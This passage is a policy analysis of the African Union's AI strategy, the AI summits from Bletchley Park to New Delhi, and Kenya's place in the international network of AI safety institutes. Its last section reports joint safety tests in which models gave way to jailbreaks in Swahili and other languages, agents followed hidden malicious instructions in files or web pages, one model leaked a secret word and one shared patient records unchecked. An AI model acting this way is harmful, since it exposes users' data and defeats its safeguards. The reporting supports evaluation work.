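In May the drafters recommended effective regulation of AI-based surveillance, particularly where it hampers groups that defend other people's rights. The July version of that section replaced this recommendation with one on protecting children online, though unlawful surveillance stayed on the list of risks. Activists had already raised concerns about surveillance in some African countries. In Uganda, police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists objected that the government had a poor human rights record. In Zimbabwe, activists feared that the authorities would use new cameras in the city of Bulawayo to watch citizens.

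The language about minorities also softened. The May summary mentions ethnic minorities among the groups AI might discriminate against, and racial stereotypes among the risks of generative AI. The July summary mentions neither. The May draft asked governments to make sure that AI does not harm "marginalised, vulnerable or underserved populations". The July text instead asks for governance that respects diversity and gender equality.

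The AU also scaled back its plans for representing Africa in global debates. The May draft proposed an African Alliance on AI that would act as a political bloc, but by July this had become a coordination mechanism under the AU Commission. The May draft also named visas as a possible barrier to attending meetings in rich countries and proposed visa-free movement within Africa for people with AI skills. The July text omits both points and includes only a general aim of making movement easier.

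The July summary gives information integrity and media literacy their own action area, which the May summary did not, and the July safety section adds a passage on cyberattacks and international law. The May draft gave the cost of launching the regional programmes as the placeholder "ZZZ million", which the AU removed in July without adding a figure.

The AU gave no reasons for these edits, and some may have been ordinary trimming. The surveillance cut is harder to explain that way, because the section it came from got longer. A more likely explanation is that governments buy and run most of these surveillance systems, and a council of governments had to adopt the text. A focus on catastrophic risk is unlikely to explain the cut, since the AU gave that risk almost no space in either version.

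### What the AU says about existential risk

The clearest reference to existential risk is in a recommendation about diplomacy. The July text asks the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The May draft uses the same phrase but gives the role to the proposed Alliance and includes "decision-making" as well as debates. Neither version of the recommendation explains which risks the drafters meant. An annex to the May draft discusses "strong" AI, meaning a system that could perform the full range of human cognitive tasks, and adds that no such system exists yet.

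Other passages touch on the subject without using the words. The AU wants African-led research into short-, medium- and long-term risks. It also proposes an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build novel, large-scale AI systems with significant effects on African societies. The board would have strong formal power over advanced AI, but the companies that build the most capable models work elsewhere and would have no reason to apply. The AU also cites a 2021 resolution in which its human rights body, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, called on states to maintain human control over AI and said that this should become a human rights principle.

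In the strategy's section on safety and security, "safe" mostly means that intruders cannot get into a system and that data does not leak. The AU took the section's list of threats from generative AI from a British government paper, an annex to a discussion paper on frontier AI, which it credits in a footnote. The list covers threats to the digital sphere, to political systems and societies, and to physical security. The AU added its own concerns, such as election disinformation and online violence against women. It also warned that a military AI system could wrongly predict a conflict, leading each side to raise its guard in response to the other until the prediction came true.

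Before the strategy, AU documents described very advanced AI mainly as beneficial. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) reviews 99 AU policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024. A 2017 text presented artificial general intelligence as a future way to integrate all industries, and another early statement called AI "the last invention of humanity". Later documents are more practical, and more negative when they discuss war. By 2024 the AU was reporting that warring parties in Libya routinely used autonomous weapons and that the Somali armed group al-Shabaab flew drones to watch AU troops. It called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Turobov also finds that the AU has been persistently concerned since 2022 about surveillance of journalists and threats to press freedom, a concern he considers underrated abroad.

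### Development comes first

Four of the AU strategy's fifteen action areas deal mainly with risk: governance, information integrity, ethics, and technical standards for safety. The rest concern adoption, start-ups, data, skills, research, investment, and partnerships.

Iluobe and Selvan found the same weighting across the continent in the official statements and national strategies they collected. They read every document in full and coded it by hand, having decided that the collection was too small and too mixed for statistical methods. Each strategy received grades for its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and its institutional detail. All fourteen strategies, including the AU's, scored "High" on development. The grades for safety varied much more:

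| Attention to safety | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety but its leaders' speeches scored low, so a reader's view of Ethiopian priorities depends on which source they read. Morocco's speeches were the only exception on development, scoring "Medium".

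The grades are rough. The thirty-five statements come from eleven speakers, about three each. Iluobe and Selvan included only occasions on which AI was the main subject, and left out some material because of language. They do not say where "Medium" ends and "High" begins, and do not report testing whether a second reader would give the same grades. They also count twelve countries in the introduction but thirteen in the methods section and the table. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the governments that have thought about AI most.

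The categories need more caution than the grades. Iluobe and Selvan divide safety into "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, and "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology, and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They say the division is their own but builds on earlier classifications. They conclude that existing strategies give seemingly no attention to structural risks. But Kenya's strategy, by their own account, deals with data colonialism and the power of platforms, and the AU's list includes foreign influence and the AI divide. These are structural risks on an ordinary reading of their definition. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that African governments say very little about the dangers of increasingly capable frontier models.

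They also dispute a common defence of these priorities, which treats safety as a luxury that poor countries can buy later. They reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived, and that dependence on foreign systems is growing and will be hard to undo. They add that large technology companies help to decide which issues governments treat as urgent. The defence still has some force. The AU estimates that about 590 million Africans have no electricity, and a health minister with unlit clinics may reasonably spend the next dollar on power lines. But it is a weaker reason to neglect precautions that cost little, such as telling people how to appeal against an automated decision.

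The coding is consistent with the claim that pursuing access draws attention away from every kind of risk, but it cannot prove this, because a government that cared less about development might have written no more about safety.

### A second African list, under imported headings

Segun and Adams wrote their agenda with Canadian and British funding and 23 co-authors, most of them at African institutions. The AU thanks Rachel Adams, who leads the Global Center on AI Governance, for contributing to its strategy, so the agenda is not entirely independent of that strategy.

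The group took its three risk categories, malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, directly from the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, which the group calls the gold standard in the field. Segun and colleagues filled these categories with African cases. Malicious use covers threats to democracy, manipulation of public opinion, external influence, militarisation, cybercrime, and harm to women and girls. Malfunction covers unreliable and biased systems, and systemic risk covers jobs and the environment.

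The paper's evidence is much more concrete than the AU's. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. The telecoms company MTN introduced a chatbot for customer queries, and this affected the number of call-centre staff. Meta's content filters flagged posts wrongly 77 per cent of the time in the Middle East and North Africa in 2020. In Ethiopia, they missed hate speech during the Tigray war. Few of the examples involve frontier AI, although the paper defines AI safety as a field concerned with frontier models.

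The borrowed headings sometimes fit badly. Segun and colleagues describe African countries becoming dependent on Chinese and American cloud providers, and cite a $1 billion digital project that Microsoft announced for Kenya in 2024. They had to classify this dependence as malicious use, which they define as intentional misuse or weaponisation. But a company that builds a data centre is not intentionally misusing AI, even if the host country has little control over the centre.

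The phrase "loss of control" in the heading on militarisation could cause a more serious confusion. In most writing on catastrophic risk, it refers to AI systems that escape human oversight. The cases under this heading instead involve armed groups that might seize AI-enabled weapons from a military base, mercenaries who use AI without supervision, and terrorists who use open models for propaganda. Anyone counting how often African authors mention loss of control would mistake this passage for one about AI escaping oversight.

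Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

- governance rooted in human rights, with the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI safety institute that tests local models and obtains enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones
- public education about AI
- an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a permanent annual AU forum on AI safety, with an initial mandate of at least ten years

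The AU's strategy already included the forum, as an annual conference, and part of the institute, as a centre of excellence on AI safety. The language tests are more distinctive, and would address failures that neither the AU's list of risks nor an English-language test for weapons knowledge would reveal.

The case for an institute rests partly on a figure from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. Its researchers found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed (26.8 per cent). They collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the AU's strategy, so the figure cannot be used to judge the strategy. Segun and colleagues welcome it as a big step forward, but they find little in it on technical measures such as detecting misinformation, and they warn that its success depends on what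 member states do.

### What has happened since adoption

The AU's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for developing governance frameworks and national strategies, raising funds, and setting up an advisory board and centres of excellence.

The most definite step so far concerns peace and security. The AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, discussed AI on 13 June 2024, between the May draft and the final strategy. UNOAU's *AUPSC Communiqué*, a summary by the UN's office to the AU, reports that the Council stressed AI's potential to "revolutionise societies". The meeting led to an advisory group, which the strategy also called for. The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* describes the group's members as regional representatives, AU departments, and partners from the UN and think tanks. They have a four-year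 term and must report every six months on subjects that include early warning, misinformation and the ethics of military AI.

The Council has since returned to AI several times. In March 2025 the new chair of the AU Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, told its ministers that AI held immense promise for Africa's development, according to *AU Highlights AI's Transformative Potential for Peace, Security and Governance* (2025) by ENA, Ethiopia's state news agency. On 9 March 2026 the Council met on women's leadership against AI-related threats and violence through technology, and on 16 April its ministers discussed AI, governance and security. At the April meeting Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, called for African systems of monitoring, early warning and rapid response against information manipulation (APA News, *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*). Segun and colleagues had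 proposed a similar early warning system eight months earlier. Dersso and Habu (2026) argue in their title, *From Optimism to AI Realism*, that the Council's outlook has changed, and write that AI has developed faster than national or international guardrails.

More governments also have strategies. In July 2024 the AU counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy. Nine of the thirteen countries in Iluobe and Selvan's table were not among those six. The AU is not responsible for the whole increase, since its May draft listed four of the nine (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) as already working on a strategy.

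Progress on safety testing has been slower. In August 2025 Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa, though Kenya belongs to the international network of such institutes.

The AU's record on data protection is a reason to expect delays. Akana and King'ori point out in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that the AU's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data came into force only in 2023, when a fifteenth state ratified it. The AI strategy is not a treaty, so it needs no ratification, but governments are not obliged to follow it. National law may have an effect sooner. Data protection authorities in Senegal and Morocco have already taken action against facial recognition, the kind of surveillance on which the AU dropped its own recommendation.

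The AU plans to review the strategy in 2027 and to begin its core projects in 2028.

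## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In May 2024, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed a ministerial statement about AI systems that might deceive people, copy themselves without permission and evade human oversight. The strategy that the African Union adopted two months later gave such dangers almost no space. Much of the difference is due to the occasion. The three governments were taking part in a series of AI summits that Britain had started six months earlier to discuss frontier models, and ministers at a summit mostly address the topics its host has chosen. Later hosts chose other topics. When India held the fourth summit in February 2026, governments endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "risk".

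None of the summit texts is binding, but they show what governments were willing to call important and what work they then agreed to do.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the first summit to identify next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, announced a limit of about 100 places, split roughly between ministers, company heads, and academics and civil society. He attributed the limit to the size of the venue and the wish for a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

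Twelve of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration were from the Global South: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Civil society from these regions had a much smaller presence. The UK government's official attendee list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 entries under academia and civil society, of which six are from the Global South. Four of those six are from China, Singapore and the Emirates, and the other two are the African Union's human rights commission and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. The list includes no trade unions.

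Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, Cantwell-Corn (2023) sets out their complaint that Sunak had arranged a closed event about "remote 'existential risks'" on terms that suited the companies building the systems. They named harms that people already suffered, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. The signatories included international union confederations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and people at the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute were also on the summit's guest list.

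In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address, and called all of them "critically important". But they called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier models, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed an agenda of shared scientific research and national safety policies, both focused on frontier risk. In the one passage on developing countries, they welcomed policies that could help those countries build AI capacity. Bias and the AI divide therefore counted as concerns but did not shape the agenda.

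The guest list was also shorter on the second day, when leaders of ten countries and the European Union (EU) met AI companies to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists no African or Latin American country among them. Singapore was the only one of the twelve Global South signatories at the meeting.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together and widened its subject to three goals, "safety, innovation and inclusivity". But they reused the Bletchley invitation list, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The leaders' declaration lists the same ten countries, plus the EU, as the second-day meeting at Bletchley. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three Seoul texts, including a longer statement by ministers from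 27 countries and the EU. Eleven of the 27 countries were from the Global South. China sent a delegation but did not sign.

Five of those eleven (Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria) do not appear on the UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The list may be incomplete, or their ministers may have joined by video. If the five signed remotely, they fit a pattern Okolo and Raji object to, in which Global Majority countries "sign onto agreements after they have been drafted". The list also includes nine academic and civil society bodies, compared with 46 at Bletchley, and none of the nine is from Africa or Latin America.

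The ministers went further than the Bletchley signatories on catastrophic risk. They warned that a model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight. They planned to define when such risks become severe and to have proposals ready before the next summit. In the same statement, they also did more for other concerns by asking for safety tests that consider "cultural and linguistic diversity", proposing joint research with developing countries and pledging to help bridge AI divides between and within countries.

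The UK government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", the effects of AI on society as a whole, including deepfakes and cyberattacks. Adam Cantwell-Corn, whose organisation had helped write the Bletchley letter, told Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024) that this wider view of risk was the summit's main advance. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, also thought governments should discuss speculative and existing harms together. But Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said unions and civil society were still largely missing.

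### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it jointly with India. Safety became one of five themes, alongside AI for the public good, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The agenda omitted the possibility that AI could escape human control, and Anne Bouverot, who led the French preparations, said there was no evidence of that risk today. Euronews (2025) described France as "open for business".

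Civil society had at least one better way to take part, a working group on AI governance that met for seven months before the summit. Its members were 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Its chairs, Singh and Verdier (*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*), came from the Indian IT ministry and the French foreign ministry. Their task was to find points of consensus and identify the needs of AI governance, among which they included safety frameworks.

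Young campaigners from Bangladesh, Ghana, India, Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere wrote to the organisers from outside the summits. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues gave three possible reasons why Global South countries were absent: the hosts had not invited them, they lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda did not reflect their concerns. Inviting more countries would address only the first. Their requests covered both present and future harms, which are usually treated separately. They wanted AI safety institutes in the Global South, a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, human rights assessments before companies deploy a system, and stress tests for language and cultural bias.

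About sixty countries signed the Paris statement, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused. *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety* summarises their reasons: Britain thought the statement inadequate on global governance and national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation". Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, adds that Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had signed at Bletchley but not in Paris. The signatories commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, but made no promises about catastrophic risk.

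That omission angered many safety researchers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, read a leaked draft and called the failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that the science called for leaders to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed the opportunity. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". In Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the Paris organisers left follow-up on that promise out of the programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank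 RUSI.

Bouverot's answer, that nobody had evidence of AI escaping control, was at best partial, because it did not cover help with chemical or biological weapons, which the ministers in Seoul had listed first. Rebecca Finlay, who leads the industry-backed Partnership on AI, offered a different defence in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), saying that the right people were having the right conversations at the summit, whatever the official outcome. The harder disagreement is over whether the omission was a loss. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* welcomed it, arguing that speculative risks had always distracted governments from real and urgent ones.

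If that were right, deployment harms should have received more attention after the change. But according to Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, many attendees found the Paris summit more like a trade show for AI than a forum for managing it.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first in the series with a Global South country as its main host. India had helped to lead the preparations for Paris, and it made access central to its own summit. The declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto that translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The organisers arranged the work under seven pillars, called chakras, and each pillar had at least one product, such as a charter, a playbook or a platform.

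| Pillar | What came with it |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI across regions |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
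| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about adoption |
| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on AI infrastructure |

The governments committed themselves to very little of this. In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, they "take note" of most of these products and "recognize" the rest, using verbs that are among the weakest in diplomacy. The Bletchley signatories wrote "we resolve" four times, a phrase that does not appear in the New Delhi text.

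The governments discuss anything like safety only in the pillar on security. They call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", and they recognise the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks that allow innovation. They come closest to catastrophic risk in a clause saying that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects", which they do not explain, remains important. A ministry could read this as a reference to bioweapons, stolen model files or ordinary hacking, and it would not have to do anything under any of these readings.

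The wording was also fixed before the delegates arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to EU governments on 10 February, contains a version that differs from the final text only in small corrections and the list of signatories. The covering note describes this version as "revised", so governments may have influenced an earlier draft. Similarly, EU governments approved the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before that summit opened (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025). Anyone who wants to change a summit text therefore has a far better chance in the weeks beforehand than at the summit itself.

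By 24 February, 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Of the 89 countries, 45 are from the Global South, compared with 12 of the 28 at Bletchley, and 12 are African, compared with three. Based on the regional totals, at least two dozen must be among the 118 countries that the UN's advisers had found to be part of none of the AI governance processes they sampled. The United States and China both signed. Nigeria, which had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, was not on the list.

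### What followed

Investors made the largest promises. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China* (2026) reports that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the summit a "grand success" and said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". Many people had hoped for a way for middle powers to shape AI and keep its benefits from concentrating in a few American and Chinese companies, and some left with mixed feelings. If investors keep their promises, they will narrow the AI divide for India, but a data centre outside Mumbai would not obviously help Mozambique or Fiji, which signed the same declaration and got a voluntary charter.

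The summit also produced voluntary commitments to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). This result is smaller but closer to what African researchers have asked for. Such evaluations test whether a model works in the languages and settings where people will use it, and could catch wrong dosage advice like that in the invented case of Maru. Nobody has to carry them out, so the commitments count in the strong sense only once somebody publishes results for languages that developers had neglected.

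### Which harms are missing

Word counts give a rough check on how far the summits' subject moved. The table compares the government texts from Bletchley, the ministers' statement from Seoul and the New Delhi declaration, counting section headings but not titles or lists of signatories.

| Word or phrase | Bletchley | Seoul | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk, risks | 18 | 22 | 0 |
| safe, safety | 15 | 26 | 0 |
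| human rights | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| developing countries | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| access, accessible, accessibility | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| voluntary | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The New Delhi text is the shortest of the three, but its length cannot explain why it never mentions developing countries. It also doesn't contain "inclusive" or "sustainable", which are both in the title of the Paris statement, although CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) and others describe the New Delhi text as inclusive. Such counts miss ideas expressed in other words. For instance, the New Delhi governments wrote about affordable connectivity for "all countries", which is a promise to developing countries that doesn't name them.

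The New Delhi declaration mentions none of the harms that civil society raised in the Bletchley letter, whether dismissal by algorithm, loan profiling, surveillance or predictive policing. The governments did address the use of AI for development, which Podar and colleagues had requested in Paris. They wrote nothing about the requests on autonomous weapons, human rights assessments or bias in language models, though the voluntary evaluations partly address bias.

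Safety advocates' requests fared no better. After Paris, the American AI company Anthropic asked that the next summit focus on the need for democracies to keep their lead, the risks of AI, and the coming economic transitions. The governments at New Delhi addressed only the economic transitions, in their principles on reskilling. Russell's complaint about Paris applies even more to New Delhi, where the governments did not even commend the earlier work on safety. Vaishnaw's defence, the scale of investment, answers the criticism that the summits had never delivered anything to a country in the Global South, but it does not answer Russell's complaint, because more data centres do not make a dangerous model safer.

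### Did a Global South host let local priorities in?

The AI divide, which the Bletchley governments had mentioned only in passing, was the main subject in New Delhi. The emphasis there on infrastructure, skills and adoption matches what African governments put in their own strategies. Writing before New Delhi, Okolo and Raji had criticised the lack of Global Majority leadership at the first three summits and called India's turn as host a positive signal.

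The same governments have also stated fears about AI, but the New Delhi text omits most of them. Of the ten risks in the AU's strategy, it touches on three: the AI divide, job displacement (through reskilling) and the environment (through energy efficiency). The other seven, including bias, privacy and disinformation, are absent. So are armed conflict and discrimination, which African and Latin American experts rated among their most serious concerns. A summit hosted by a Global South country therefore produced a text that includes what governments wanted from AI but almost nothing of what people had said AI was doing to them.

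A rival reading is that investment and access pushed out both kinds of risk. The counts fit this reading, but India cannot fully explain the shift, because catastrophic risk had already lost its place and the commercial tone had begun in Paris, where France was the main host. The search for signatures may also have contributed. The United States rejected the Paris statement but accepted New Delhi's a year later, as did China, Iran and Russia. A text that all four will endorse has little room for human rights or for limits on frontier companies. India may have dropped such language to win those signatures, or it may never have wanted it. An early draft with a sentence on harms that was later deleted would help settle this, but the draft of 10 February already lacks such language.

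In the official summit texts, attention to catastrophic risk and attention to deployment harms mostly moved together. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the crowding-out argument, which predicts that attention to deployment harms should have risen as attention to catastrophic risk fell. Seoul's ministers wrote the most detailed passages on weapons and loss of control, and they also wrote about linguistic diversity in testing and joint research with developing countries. By New Delhi both kinds of passage had gone. Four summits under different hosts are a small sample, however. The Bletchley governments also scheduled work on frontier risk alone, so the letter-writers of 2023 may still have been right about that meeting.

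Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN advisory body, gives a reason why a summit might concentrate on catastrophic risk. He argues that countries can deal with bias and unsafe products by making existing human rights norms and liability laws apply to AI, but no law anywhere draws red lines around systems that humans cannot control or contain. This argument assumes that the existing laws work. Kenyan households overcharged by their government's insurance model have reason to want an international text on deployment harms, if only to quote it at home. The New Delhi declaration provides no such text and draws no red lines.

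Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, a month after the UN's second dialogue on AI governance. Any host could, with little effort, adopt Podar and colleagues' suggestion to ask governments that did not attend a summit to comment afterward on its resolutions and propose items for the next agenda.

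## The network of AI safety institutes and Kenya's place in it

Governments can name a risk in a summit declaration without having anyone test for it. That testing falls mostly to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models. Other countries rely on their results because few governments can test an imported model themselves. If no institute has tested for a particular fault, a health ministry checking whether a chatbot is safe will find no evidence of that fault, even if the chatbot has it.

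### Ten founding members

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments also announced that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November 2024, ten institutes and government offices met in San Francisco and launched a network. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four priorities: research, joint testing, shared guidance on interpreting tests, and inclusion. Under inclusion, the members planned to share information and tools with countries "at all levels of development". They did not say how new members could join.

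In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement contains no promise to countries at all levels of development. Dropping the word "safety" need not narrow the work, since members can measure wrong dosage advice as well as hacking skill, but it leaves open what they will measure.

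Kenya is the network's only African member. Philip Thigo, the government's technology envoy and a member of the UN advisory body, represented it in San Francisco. According to the Kenya News Agency, he said the network aimed to make the benefits of innovation accessible to all nations. Segun and colleagues found that Africa still lacked a dedicated institute, but Kenya could join because the network also admits "government mandated offices". The reports on the network's joint tests nevertheless call the Kenyan team "Kenya AISI", for AI safety institute.

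Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of Kenya's capacity in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They conclude that Kenya has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but find no public record of computing power set aside for testing. They count four Kenyan authors and twelve from Singapore on the report of the network's multilingual test.

### Orembo's argument

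Liz Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Her essay *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), published in July shortly after the first UN dialogue on AI governance, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people, acting autonomously, hacking or helping to make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise where people use the system, and include discrimination, exclusion, surveillance, language failures and decisions that nobody can challenge.

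She argues from this that deployment risks depend on the organisation using a system and the society around it. The same model can therefore be safe in one country and harmful in another, even if it passes every frontier test.

Orembo argues that safeguards such as risk tiers, transparency reports and voluntary commitments depend on working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, reliable electricity, formal jobs that generate records, and a press that exposes failures. Where these are missing, a company can disclose a fault and face no consequences. She says the institutes concentrate on model risks, and few countries in the Global South belong to their network. Those outside it rely on evidence from abroad, and deployment risks stay "systematically under-measured". She calls the worries about frontier models legitimate, but argues that global coordination on safety will spread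 an incomplete definition of it.

Credit scoring, one of her examples, shows how this could work. Suppose a lender in a country where most people work without a contract buys a scoring model trained on borrowers with salaries and bank statements. The model gives low scores to people without them. Of 1,000 market traders who apply, 800 would repay a loan. The model approves 100, and 90 of them repay. The lender sees a repayment rate of 90 per cent and concludes that the model works. Nobody notices the other 710 traders who would have repaid, because people who never got a loan leave no repayment record. Without an appeal process, the mistake can last for years. If lenders had to explain refusals and an ombudsman took complaints, some of those traders would complain and a pattern would emerge.

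Safety institutes would probably not see this model, because it is far from the frontier. A bilingual test would not reveal its fault either. But if the medical translation system that Orembo also mentions garbles instructions in a language its developers neglected, a few speakers of that language can find the fault in a laboratory before any patient relies on it. Her category of deployment risks therefore includes some failures that better tests would catch and others that need a regulator, a complaints office or a court.

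### What the joint tests covered

Orembo does not discuss the network's joint testing exercises, which partly address her complaint about languages. The members have published three, and all of them included Swahili.

In the network's first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, on mathematics, reading and multilingual ability, the last in fourteen languages. They wanted to learn how to run a test together, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. No African institution has a documented role in that analysis.

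The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards hold across languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes put questions to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models anyone can download, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The questions covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

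Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, mostly by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Swahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some harms. Kenya's reviewers found answers that mixed Swahili with English, and some that gave part of the dangerous instructions before mentioning that the act was illegal. One model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

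The translated questions did not always suit the local culture. Japan's institute had supplied privacy questions written for Japan, so a Telugu reviewer had to assess an answer about whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting questions to each culture, and warn that they ran most of the tests only once.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents in nine languages, again including Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. Britain led a separate part that tested hacking skills.

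Agents passed 35 per cent of the Swahili tasks, compared with about 40 per cent in English. The choice of model mattered more than the language, with the larger model passing 51 per cent of the Swahili tasks and the smaller one 20 per cent. The smaller model is open, which may make it more attractive to a ministry with little money. Even the larger model agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking. A failed task does not always mean harm occurred, because agents also failed if they refused a harmless request or could not work their tools.

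In Swahili, the AI graders were a bigger problem than the agents. The two models that judged the agents' behaviour disagreed with Kenya's human reviewers about 40 per cent of the time. They generally disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and they were too lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on automated grading could therefore overstate an agent's safety in the languages where it has the fewest people who could catch the error.

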